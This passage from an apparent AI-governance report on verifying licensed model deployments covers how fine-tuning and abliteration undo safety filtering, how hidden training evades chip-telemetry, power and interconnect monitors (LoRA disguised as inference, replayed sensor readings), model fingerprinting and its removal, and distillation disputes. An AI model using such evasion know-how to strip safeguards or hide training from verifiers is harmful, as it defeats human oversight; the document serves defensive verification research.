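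The most promising result comes from adding a second step to filtering. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed medical documents from the pretraining text and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, used some of them for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to make a model of about 1 billion weights predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold for the smallest model tested, which suggests that the method may improve with model size. But one modern AI chip can train the 1-billion-weight model on 2.09 million tokens in about half a minute.

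*DETER* reports that a filtered model resisted 0.10 million tokens of fine-tuning, while *Deep Ignorance* reports 305 million, about three thousand times as many. The papers used different models and filters, but they also measured recovery differently. *DETER* counted tokens until the model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, while *Deep Ignorance* tested whether the model could answer questions about biological threats. The ability to predict text seems to return sooner than the ability to answer questions. Even after a longer attack, the model in *DETER* was still worse at medical questions than a model that had only been filtered. A licensor who reads that a model withstood a certain number of tokens of fine-tuning should therefore ask what the model still could not do afterwards.

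### When the operator supplies the information

Filtering removes facts from a model, but the model can still use those facts if they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used another AI model to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biological threats from summaries of published papers. When they put the relevant summary in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the summary, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a summary in the prompt.

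A small model may add little when it is given a one-page summary, because someone who can find the right document can also read it without the model's help. A frontier model could add more by combining hundreds of documents and explaining where an experiment went wrong. A state could also give it restricted papers that no search engine would find.

Doing this does not change the weights, so the operator breaks no ban on fine-tuning. A hash of the weights would match, and recomputing the answer would confirm it as genuine. Only someone who reads the prompts, or a filter outside the model that screens them, could detect a problem.

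### The size of the job at the example site

Training a model takes about

operations = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active weights, those that each token passes through, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 6 is a rule of thumb: for each weight and token, about two operations go into the prediction and four into working out how to adjust the weight.

Suppose the example site's model has 100 billion active weights and the operator fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens. At the batch size O'Brien and colleagues used, that is about 300 steps, within the range in which outside testers broke the defences added after training. The job takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second needs 15,000 seconds, or a little over 4 chip-hours. The site has 24,000 chip-hours a day, so the job uses less than 0.02 per cent of one day's capacity.

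The same formula gives about 9 chip-hours for the 305-million-token attack on the *Deep Ignorance* model. Maiwald and colleagues estimated close to 10 from the reported running times. They assume a slightly slower chip, which would raise the 4 chip-hours to 5.

| Job on the example model | Chip-hours | Share of one day's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2.09 million tokens, the amount that undid *DETER* | 0.9 | 0.004% |
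| 10 million tokens | 4.2 | 0.017% |
| 305 million tokens, as in *Deep Ignorance* | 127 | 0.5% |
| 10 million tokens, tried with 40 different settings | 167 | 0.7% |
| A $1 million programme, at $4 per chip-hour | 250,000 | More than ten full days |

These token counts come from much smaller models and are unlikely to carry over exactly. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more text to recover what a filter had removed. If the example model needed ten times as many tokens as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, the fine-tuning would take about 1,270 chip-hours, or 5 per cent of a day.

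Tse and colleagues argue that, for the largest open-weight models, the risk comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning such models takes substantial computing power and expertise. A licensed operator has both. If it diverted 1 per cent of its chips, it could run the 10-million-token job 57 times a day, or finish the 305-million-token one in about 13 hours. A programme on the scale OpenAI imagined would take almost three years at that rate, so an operator in a hurry would have to divert far more of its chips. Abliteration involves no training run, so it would not appear in this accounting.

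## Detecting unapproved training and checking approved fine-tuning

A licence for the example site might allow inference only. Any training on the site's chips would then be a breach, and the verifier would not need to find out what the operator was training or why. An approved software image with no training code already prevents training, as long as the chips' protected environment stays secure. The verifier needs other checks in case the operator compromises that environment or runs some chips outside it.

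These checks have to detect training jobs that use little compute. By the estimate in the previous section, fine-tuning the model on 10 million tokens takes a little over 4 chip-hours, or about half an hour on one of the site's 125 servers.

### How training differs from inference

Training adds two stages to inference: a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and an update, which changes the weights. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) points out that training therefore uses about three times as much energy per token as inference.

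Training also takes more memory. Besides the weights, the chips must hold the gradients (the calculated changes) and the optimiser state, a running record of earlier steps used in the update. With AdamW, a common update method, this state is twice the size of the weights. For the example model, the weights, gradients and optimiser state together come to about 4 TB if they all use the same precision. A server with eight 192 GB chips holds about 1.5 TB, so ordinary fine-tuning would need at least three servers. LoRA, which trains only a small add-on file, avoids most of the extra memory and could fit on one server.

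When several copies of a model train together, they have to combine their gradients after every step, which sends huge amounts of data between servers, while copies that answer customers work independently. The exchange also makes power use rise and fall, because chips draw less power while waiting for gradients than while calculating. In a large run, this cycle repeats about once a second.

### Reading the chips' own sensors

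NVIDIA chips report their own temperature, power draw, memory use and other conditions. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine such readings once a second during about 1,400 runs on nine types of chip. They used the recordings to build a classifier that separated training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It mislabelled other work as training 3.06 per cent of the time.

If a verifier classified each of the example site's 1,000 chips every 30 seconds, that error rate would produce about 88,000 false alarms a day. A half-hour training job on eight chips would add about 500 genuine alarms. A real site should produce fewer false alarms, because the verifier could train the classifier on the site's own inference service and wait for several alarms in a row from the same chips before responding. Rahman and Tajdari also report perfect accuracy on new, undisguised runs when the classifier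 had data from all nine types of chip.

They then spent five rounds disguising training runs and improving the classifier in response. Disguises that spread the work over several chips nearly always failed. The classifier did worst when the evader had studied its previous version and used a new kind of disguise, detecting between 43 and 87 per cent of the training. The lowest figure was for LoRA training mixed with ordinary inference, the disguise that would best suit an operator with a small training job.

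The operator's own software normally collects these readings, so a dishonest operator could replay readings recorded during genuine inference. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if the hardware protects the counters from tampering and signs each reading.

### Measuring power from outside

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) identify workloads without relying on the operator's software. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and took 10 million readings a second. From five seconds of readings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on language models that were not in its training data. The update at the end of a training step was especially easy to recognise because the chip is then mostly moving data in memory, and its power draw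 briefly dips.

Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the others. It caught three of them at least 99 per cent of the time, but it caught LoRA mixed with inference only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looks for the dip in power raised this to at least 98 per cent. But they designed that rule with this disguise in mind, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how well the method would catch a new disguise. They also tested only one chip, and every training recording contained at least one complete update. The example site would need 1,000 probes, all out of the operator's reach.

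A meter on the building's power supply would need far less equipment. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for the once-a-second cycle of a large training run. The cycle's timing drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, so they used a sonar method that can follow a drifting tone. On simulated power data, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Only one of eight disguises defeated it. Varying the amount of work in each step to an extreme degree hid the training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs.

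These results are for a run that takes over most of the site, accounting for 90 per cent of the AI chips' peak power in the simulation. The normal background includes four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, each accounting for 1.25 per cent. At the example site, that is the power of about 12 chips, so the method would treat a job on eight chips as background. The job would also end long before the meter had collected a day of readings.

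Kimpson and colleagues argue that hiding from the meter takes a lot of extra computing. In small experiments, the one disguise that worked needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing to train a model equally well. That would be a serious burden for a developer with thousands of chips and a run lasting months. For the 4-chip-hour job, it adds 4 to 11 chip-hours, which is still less than a tenth of one per cent of the example site's daily chip-hours.

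All of this evidence comes from laboratory runs or simulation. More realistic tests have begun, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification equipment. The startup Lucid Computing has fitted out racks of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes.

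### Counting chip-hours

Compute accounting compares the work an operator declares with the work its chips could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a data centre that keeps a register of its chips' activities. The verifier checks the entries, for instance by rerunning some of the recorded computations, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating total compute from sensors such as power meters, so that the verifier does not have to rely on the operator's figure.

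This works only if the verifier knows how quickly the chips could have done the declared work. If the operator reports an hour for a batch of answers that an efficient server could produce in 57 minutes, it gains three minutes for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues list this estimate among the problems that still need research. At the example site, a 5 per cent error would hide 1,200 chip-hours a day, nearly 300 times the size of the job the verifier is looking for. To find that job, the verifier would have to account for more than 99.98 per cent of the site's time, including every crash, restart and period of low demand.

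Baker and colleagues considered much larger projects, with thousands of chips running for several months. Two thousand chips running for three months supply about 4.3 million chip-hours, roughly a million times as many as the small job needs. At a licensed site, accounting is useful for ruling out large breaches. Even accounting accurate only to 1 per cent would force the operator to spread a secret $1 million training programme over years.

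### Checking what the chips hold in memory

The verifier can also check the chips' memory by registering a hash of the approved weights and comparing it with a hash of the weights a chip is using. The verifier can't trust the operator's software to do this, because it could report the right hash while the chip ran something else. Scher and Thiergart describe a separate secure processor, fitted beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure, that could compare the chip's memory with the declared work. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

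A hash mismatch would reveal altered weights however the operator had altered them, even by abliteration, which none of the methods above would detect. But LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and stores its changes in an add-on file, so the hash still matches. To rule out such a file, the verifier also has to account for the rest of the memory.

The verifier can check that spare memory holds no hidden files by filling it with random data and then asking for randomly chosen pieces of that data. Random data can't be compressed, so an operator that keeps a file of its own there has no room for some of the verifier's data and can't return it on request. The answers must also arrive quickly, or the operator could store the missing data on another machine and fetch it when asked. Disconnecting the network during the test prevents this.

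With the 1 TB model loaded, eight 192 GB chips have about 536 GB of free memory. A 200 MB LoRA file takes up less than 0.04 per cent of that. By the sampling formula used earlier for recomputed outputs, 1,000 random requests would have a 31 per cent chance of revealing the gap, and 10,000 would have a 98 per cent chance. For a 10 MB file, the same chance of detection would take 20 times as many requests.

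*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper published by MIRI, includes resource accounting and this kind of memory wiping among its extra defences. But wiping takes time. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates about 24 hours for a system built on NVIDIA's GB200, mainly because disks are slow to write, and about 43 minutes for one tray of chips without the disks.

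Taking every chip out of service for 43 minutes a day would reduce the example site's capacity by 3 per cent. If the wipe included the disks, the same 3 per cent reduction would allow about one wipe a month. Even if the verifier wiped each server at a random moment each day, the chance of interrupting a particular half-hour job would be only about 2 per cent.

Wiping is more useful for limiting how long an altered model can last. The licensor could ban disks from the inference racks and have the verifier's own server reload the approved weights after every wipe. The operator would then lose any altered version it had made since the previous day's wipe, unless it had moved the file elsewhere first. A LoRA file is small enough to hide on almost any device in the building, so the verifier would still have to control what leaves the racks.

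### Capping the links between groups of chips

A verifier can use the difference in traffic to obstruct training without having to recognise it. The verifier would divide the site into groups of chips, leave the fast connections inside each group alone, and cap the data that passes between groups. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested this idea in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, an analysis published by MIRI.

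Sarbakysh and Moskvin use DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, to illustrate how much more data a group of chips sends and receives in training than in inference. In each training step, a group must send about 1.3 TB of gradients to the other copies of the model and receive as much back. If a step takes ten seconds, that is about 260 GB a second. During inference, a group of 72 chips needs only about 1.4 MB a second for incoming and outgoing text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin treat these figures as rough and put the difference at about 100,000 times.

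Their experiment used two servers with two A100 chips each. Training sent 1 to 3 GB a second between the servers, while answering questions sent about 10 KB a second. Image generation used the most bandwidth of any inference task, peaking at 700 KB a second. They propose a cap of 1 MB a second for this set-up. They estimate that a 72-chip group serving text would exceed that, so a real cap would have to rise with group size.

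An operator could respond with a training method that needs less communication, such as DiLoCo, in which each server trains separately for many steps before combining its results with the others. Sarbakysh and Moskvin had the servers combine results every 500 steps, which cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The exchanges still produced bursts of 150 to 200 MB a second, so an alarm set at 1 MB a second detected them.

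A cap without an alarm would work less well against DiLoCo, because the operator could spread the exchanges out. At 1 MB a second, the transfers would take the following times:

| Data crossing the link | Amount | Time at 1 MB a second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training in the experiment | More than 10 TB | Nearly four months |
| The same training with DiLoCo | About 100 GB | 28 hours |
| Loading the example model | 1 TB | 11.6 days |
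| One exchange of a LoRA add-on | 10 to 200 MB | 10 seconds to 3 minutes |

The cap extends ordinary training of a small model to months, but it delays the DiLoCo version by only about a day. Larger models would face longer delays because their gradients are larger. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that better distributed training methods could get below the cap, and they did not test LoRA or reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference.

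Loading approved weights also exceeds the cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest first sending the weights to a server the verifier trusts, which would check them and pass them on at full speed.

Whether a cap can stop the small job depends mostly on how many chips are in a group. Scher and Thiergart give 128 as an example. At 192 GB per chip, a group that size has about 25 TB of memory, which is enough for ordinary fine-tuning of the example model. It could finish the 4-chip-hour job in about two minutes without sending anything across the capped links. Groups of eight chips would be too small for ordinary fine-tuning, so the operator would have to use LoRA, which a single group could run.

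Smaller groups may slow the service down. Developers often spread one large model over dozens or hundreds of chips, and an operator that had planned for this would have to reorganise its servers. The cap has to be physical, like the egress limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran theirs in software on the monitored machines and say that an operator could easily fake the software's reports.

### When the licence allows fine-tuning

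A bank may want to teach the model its own products and procedures, and a licence that forbids all training would make the model less valuable to it. If the licence permits approved fine-tuning, the operator has to declare each job, which gives the verifier a chance to examine it:

1. Before training, the verifier screens the data and registers a hash of it, together with the settings and the starting weights.
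2. The operator trains the model and keeps a record of the run.
3. The verifier recomputes some or all of the run from that record.
4. The verifier tests the tuned model.
5. If the model passes, the verifier registers a hash of the new weights, and the key broker may release keys for them.

The operator must commit to the data before training starts. Otherwise it could train on one dataset and present another for inspection.

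The screening can run on a sealed machine at the site, like the recomputation of outputs, to keep the bank's customer records from the licensor. Alternatively, the licensor could do the training itself on data the bank sends, as OpenAI does for customers who fine-tune its models over the internet. That removes the need to check the run, but it requires the bank to send its data off-site.

### Screening the data

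The simplest screen searches the training examples for dangerous subjects and for answers that comply with harmful requests. Anyone who prepares training data can make harmful data look harmless, so a clean result is weak evidence that a dishonest operator's data is safe. It is better evidence when the operator is honest and the risk is a dangerous document included by mistake.

An AI agent could audit a fine-tuning job more thoroughly by reading the entire dataset, questioning the model before and after training, and rating the job's risk. The verifier would need to know how often the agent misses harmful jobs and flags harmless ones.

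Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent catches half of all harmful jobs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. If an operator ran 300 honest jobs and one harmful job in a year, the agent would raise about three false alarms and have an even chance of catching the harmful job. Three or four investigations a year are manageable, unlike the thousands of daily alarms from a classifier that watches every chip. But most flagged jobs would still be honest, so a flag alone could not justify ending the licence.

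Critics of AI inspectors have pointed out that a patient operator could design its harmful jobs to look like the usual false alarms and wait until the verifier stopped taking those alarms seriously. The licence can make this harder by requiring a full recomputation and a longer test for every flagged job, whatever explanation the operator offers.

### Recording the run and recomputing it

A record of training can show that certain weights came from certain data. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed such a record, called a training transcript, for checking rules on very large training runs. A developer would keep the training data, settings and saved versions of the weights, and a verifier would rerun parts of the training to confirm that each saved version led to the next. The chips would also log occasional snapshots of the weights they held, which the verifier could compare with the transcripts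 to look for runs the developer had left out.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to fine-tuning in the cloud. Its system, AFTUNE, is designed to let a customer who supplies data to a company with a secret model check whether the company did the training it charged for.

The system divides a training run into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers over a few steps. At the edges of each block, the company saves the intermediate results, gradients, weights and optimiser state. It sends hashes of them to the customer as it goes, so it cannot change them later. After the run, the customer picks blocks at random. For each one, a trusted execution environment loads the saved state at the start of the block, repeats the calculation, and checks that the result matches the saved state at the end of the block.

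The company computed the hashes itself, so a single block proves little. But each block begins where the previous one ended, and the chain starts from two hashes that the customer can rely on. One is a hash of the original model, which the company published before it had a contract with this customer. The other is the customer's own hash of the data.

The blocks keep the check small enough to fit in the protected memory, which was 16 GB in the tests. They also limit rounding differences, which grow as a calculation gets longer, because AFTUNE restarts from a saved state at every block. In the tests, the smallest weight changes that could plant a hidden behaviour were far larger than ordinary rounding differences.

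Jin and colleagues measured how much time and storage this takes when a model trains on 2,048 examples:

| Model and method | Extra training time | Storage | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 18–36% | 131–201 GB | 21–76 seconds |
| Qwen3-14B, all weights | 11–28% | 179–304 GB | 30–122 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 16–17% | 115–118 GB | 34 seconds |
| Qwen3-14B, LoRA | 13–14% | 151–152 GB | 41 seconds |

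Larger blocks made training faster and reduced storage, but each block took longer to check. The figures for full fine-tuning are for a simple update method. With AdamW, the extra time for the Llama model rose from 21 to 33 per cent at the same block size.

Adding a third to a 4-chip-hour job takes little more than one extra chip-hour, so the delay would hardly matter at the example site. Storage is a bigger concern, because with AdamW and the paper's default settings, the saved weights and optimiser states from a 300-step run would fill about 14 TB, and the intermediate results would add to that. The files contain complete copies of the weights, so they have to stay in the building under the same protection as the original weights.

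### How much of the run to check

Jin and colleagues calculate that, for a Llama training run, checking 5 per cent of the blocks gives a 99.3 per cent chance of detecting that the company skipped half the training. A licensor cares less about skipped training than about whether the operator secretly added other data or altered the weights by hand.

If the operator replaced a tenth of the examples, checking 20 per cent of the blocks at random would catch it only 36 per cent of the time. Checking only 10 per cent, all chosen from the blocks that take in data, would catch it 98 per cent of the time, because just one block in eight takes in data and the sample would cover about 13 of those 16. Changing a tenth of the weights at a single step is harder to catch. The change may affect just one block, so even checking half the blocks has only a 50 per cent chance of catching it.

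For a small declared job, the verifier can avoid these odds by rerunning all of it, since repeating 4 chip-hours of training takes about another 4 chip-hours. The verifier should use AI chips for this. AFTUNE checks blocks on ordinary processors, and checking all 128 blocks of the Llama run on one of them would take about 1.7 hours, compared with 76 seconds for the training itself. A customer has to accept the slower check because the company will not reveal its weights, but a licensor already has the weights and can put its own sealed server at the site.

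*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a scheme in which an auditor repeats an entire training run, controlling how the chips round their results so that honest runs match exactly. The trainer and the auditor each store hashes of the weights in a tree that combines them into one short code. If the codes differ, the two sides compare hashes from the halfway point, then from the middle of the half that contains the first difference, and so on. In a run of 300 steps, about nine comparisons find the first step where the runs differ.

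Exact repetition requires the operator and the auditor to keep their software identical. Engineers who debated a related plan agreed that repeatable inference is practical, but one warned that training has many more parts that can introduce differences, and that any software update can bring those differences back. A licence could reduce the problem by allowing fine-tuning only with one approved program on one type of chip.

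AFTUNE also assumes that the trusted execution environment is secure. The tests used Intel's trusted execution environments, and the physical attacks described earlier extracted signing keys from Intel processors. If a site's operator might attempt such an attack, the verifier needs to own and guard the machine that does the checking.

A complete and accurate record shows that the declared data and settings turned the approved weights into the new ones, but not that the data was harmless. It also covers only declared jobs, so an operator could follow the whole procedure for its insurance model while running a secret job on another server. The snapshots in Shavit's proposal could catch some secret jobs, but a half-hour job could easily fall between two snapshots.

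### Testing and registering the tuned model

The final test checks directly for harmful changes in the model, whatever caused them. The verifier gives the original and tuned models the same questions, then compares how often they refuse dangerous requests and how capable their answers are. This would detect the weakened refusals in the model that the honest bank tuned on mortgage data. It would also have detected the changes in OpenAI's altered version of gpt-oss.

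The verifier should keep the questions secret, or the operator could train the model to do well on them. The verifier also has to confirm that the model being tested is the one customers will use. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test inside a trusted execution environment, which can show that the weights are the same in the test and in service.

A test covers only the behaviour the testers think to look for. Jin and colleagues note that a model can behave normally until a particular phrase appears in the prompt, and a tester who does not know the phrase is unlikely to find it. Comparing answers would also miss a change that only makes later fine-tuning easier, like the one Rosati and colleagues made to a filtered model. A full recomputation would expose such a change, because no declared training run would have produced those weights.

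If the model passes, the verifier registers its hash, and the recomputation of customers' answers has to use the new weights from then on. This is much easier with LoRA, because fifty tuned versions of the example model would take up about 50 TB as complete files but 10 GB or less as add-ons to a single original. The register then has to list each add-on with its original, because the same add-on could behave differently on another model. Once the verifier has finished checking the versions saved during training, it should also have the operator erase them, since nobody has tested them.

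## Tracing a copy that has left

Every check so far takes place at the licensed site. If a copy of the weights leaves that site, the licensor has to recognise its model elsewhere, then work out which operator leaked it. *ZK-Trace* (2026), a paper on tracing leaked models, treats these as separate problems, because proof of ownership does not identify the leaker unless each recipient's copy has its own identifier. If a licensor sent the same file to ten operators, it could prove that a stranger is running its model but not which of the ten leaked it.

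### Marks in the weights, marks in the text and natural similarities

The licensor trains a fingerprint into the weights before delivery, so anyone who copies the file copies the fingerprint with it.

A watermark is a statistical pattern in the text a model writes. Usually the server adds it while picking each token, using a secret rule that favours some tokens over others. Anyone who knows the rule can later count how often a text uses the favoured tokens. But the rule is part of the program that runs the model, and as Tse and colleagues point out, someone running the weights on their own machine can leave it out. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) instead puts the pattern into the weights of mixture-of-experts models, so a stolen copy writes watermarked text whatever program runs it.

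Tracing a copy by its natural similarities to the original needs no preparation. HuRef, described in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), compares properties of the weights that stay stable when somebody modifies a model. Methods that compare only the models' answers are much less reliable, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), because answers vary more than weights do. Natural similarities can show that a suspect model descends from the licensor's, but not which operator leaked it, because all operators' copies share them.

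### Secret prompts with unlikely answers

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, train secret pairs of prompts and answers into a model:

1. The licensor has a language model write the opening of an ordinary sentence, 16 tokens long, as the secret prompt.
2. It runs the prompt through its own model and ranks the possible next tokens by probability. It skips the top tokens that together account for 80 per cent of the probability, then picks one of the next three at random as the secret answer.
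3. It fine-tunes the model on many such pairs. To protect the model's quality, it mixes in ordinary text and pulls the weights part of the way back towards their original values after each step.
4. To test a suspect model, it sends the secret prompts and counts the matching answers.

In one example, a sentence about mountains and oceans continues with "and everything in between". The prompts look like normal requests, so a thief cannot easily filter them out. The answers are plausible but uncommon, with an average probability of 1.4 per cent under the unmarked model.

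An unrelated model could still match some answers by luck. The probability of a false match is at most

exp(−(2/M) × (m − M/k)²)

where M is the number of prompts tested, m is the number of matches the licensor requires, and k is the number of candidates from which it picked each answer, here three. If all of ten answers match, the probability of a coincidence is at most about 1 in 7,000. If the thief's own training has erased some marks and only 60 of 100 match, it is at most 1 in 1.5 million. The bound is cautious, because it allows an unrelated model to match a third of the answers, and most of the unmarked models tested came nowhere near that.

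A court would also want to know that the licensor did not invent the pairs after seeing somebody else's model. Nasery and colleagues suggest deriving the random choices from a secret key, which makes such a false claim computationally infeasible. If the licensor can prove that it deleted its version after delivery, there is less reason to suspect that the copy leaked from its own offices.

### How many marks a model can carry

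The team put 24,576 pairs into a Llama model with 8 billion weights without a significant loss of quality. An earlier method with natural-sounding prompts noticeably damaged the model beyond 256 pairs. The licensor needs a large supply because a thief who learns a secret prompt can block it, so the licensor should assume that each pair works only once. At 30 prompts per test, the team's pairs are enough for about 800 tests.

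Marking a copy takes little computing. Training 24,576 pairs into the example model would take about 7 chip-hours at the researchers' maximum of 40 passes over the data, plus some time for the ordinary text.

The loss of quality is harder to dismiss. Three other models lost around 5 per cent of their performance, which a customer paying for the best model available might notice. Stronger marks also reduce quality more. With 1,024 pairs and the measures that protect quality, the Llama model scored 61.1 on a set of standard tests, and 77 per cent of the marks survived later fine-tuning. Without those measures, 97 per cent survived but the score fell to 58.0.

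### How well the marks survive

Survival also depends on how many marks the model carries. When Nasery and colleagues inserted 8,192 marks, just over 60 per cent survived fine-tuning on a public set of instructions. Merging, which averages the weights of two models, did more damage. In an equal mix with an unmarked relative, 61 per cent of 1,024 marks survived. When the marked model contributed only a fifth of the mix, about 10 per cent survived, too few to rule out coincidence by the formula above, though a thief who dilutes the model that far also loses much of what he stole.

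Results for other schemes conflict. *DNF* (2026) reports that an older method, instructional fingerprinting, kept all its marks after fine-tuning, while another, HashChain, lost all of them. But in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), instructional fingerprinting kept between 0 and 40 per cent of its marks, depending on the model. The fine-tuning data differed between the two papers. A licensor should therefore test its marks on the kinds of training its operators are likely to do, instead of relying on one published survival rate.

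The newer schemes do better in their developers' own tests. The scheme in *Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* survived fine-tuning, quantisation and paraphrasing on models with 1 to 8 billion weights. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its marks still worked after quantisation and that most survived fine-tuning. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) stores the mark with an error-correcting code, which can restore a message when some of its bits are wrong. The mark remained largely readable after merges that badly damaged several rival schemes.

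Most of these tests cover changes an ordinary user might make without trying to hide anything. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, took the role of a hostile host and completely defeated ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the model useful. A match is therefore strong evidence that a suspect model is the licensor's, but a failure to match is only weak evidence that it is not.

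### When two operators compare copies

If every operator's copy has entirely different marks, two dishonest operators can find the marks by comparing their copies' answers. Where the answers differ, at least one may be a secret answer that identifies the copy, and the operators can avoid using it. *BlackCATT* (2026), which studies image-style classifiers and not language models, calls the standard ways of embedding such marks inherently vulnerable to this.

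Nasery and colleagues respond by giving each mark to a random share of the copies. Suppose there are 2,048 marks and each copy has a 24.3 per cent chance of receiving any one of them. Each copy then carries about 500 marks, and any two copies share about 120. Both copies give the same secret answer on the shared marks, so comparing them doesn't reveal those marks. The licensor checks which marks a suspect model still shows and accuses the operator whose list matches best. In simulations with 2,048 copies and three colluding operators, this nearly always identified one of the three when there were more than 2,048 marks, but it doesn't guarantee finding the other two.

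Larger groups of colluders require many more marks. The number needed for the team's worst-case guarantee grows with 2ᴷ × Kᴷ⁺¹, where K is the number of colluders, so going from two to three takes about 20 times as many. Tardos codes are a more efficient way of deciding which copy gets which mark. According to *ZK-Trace*, the number they need grows only with K², so the same step takes a little over twice as many.

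The team considers large coalitions unlikely because running K copies for every question takes K times as much compute. But colluders could instead average their copies into one model, which takes no more compute to run than a single copy. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) uses Tardos-type codes against averaging, and reports that its marks resist it up to a coalition size that the licensor chooses in advance. It reports identifying the licensee correctly up to 100 per cent of the time with access to the weights, and at least 98.8 per cent of the time from the outputs alone. The method can also assemble a new licensee's copy from ready-made components, without training each copy separately.

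Separate copies need the same bookkeeping as tuned versions, because each has its own hash.

### A copy that nobody else can query

The test with secret prompts requires access to the suspect model. A company that sells answers from a stolen copy has to accept questions from strangers, so the licensor can get access by opening an account under another name. The company has revenue and a reputation to lose, so the risk of discovery may deter it.

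A state that uses the copy secretly, for example to break into foreign networks, has no reason to let outsiders query it. The licensor would then need the file itself, perhaps from a defector or a seized server. A watermark built into the weights might expose a state that publishes the model's text, such as propaganda, but not one that keeps the output to itself. Fingerprints therefore add little protection against secret use, even if every mark survives.

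### Distillation: taking the ability without the weights

A rival can also distil the model without permission, by training a new model (the student) on the answers of the original (the teacher). The student acquires some of the teacher's abilities, although no weights have left the site. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies were distilling its models, according to Liu's *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (2026). The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic based the accusation on internet addresses, account data,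 patterns of behaviour and information from other companies. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* explains that the requests stood out because they were numerous, repetitive and narrowly focused.

In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts to make nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reports that OpenAI suspended users affiliated with Alibaba the same month over suspected distillation.

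Anthropic published much larger figures on 10 September, naming seven Chinese developers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives these totals:

| Developer | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
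| Zhipu (Z.ai) | More than 3.4 million | June to July |

Anthropic linked the Alibaba accounts to one another through a fixed prompt that they all used to extract Claude's reasoning, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Two days before Anthropic's report, the FBI and two other American agencies accused six Chinese companies of systematically mining American models since 2024. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

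The accused companies said little in public. DeepSeek had not commented on OpenAI's claims when Liu wrote in February, and Alibaba did not answer a request from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in June. The newspaper's report, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, who called distillation common practice and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. SenseTime was among the companies Anthropic named in September. China's commerce ministry said American officials' allegations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

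Tian's point about common practice is not a defense against the charge of using false accounts to break a provider's terms. However, the published evidence comes mostly from the accusers' own records, which outsiders cannot check. Those records show who asked for what, but they are weaker evidence of what a company later trained on.

### Evidence in the student model

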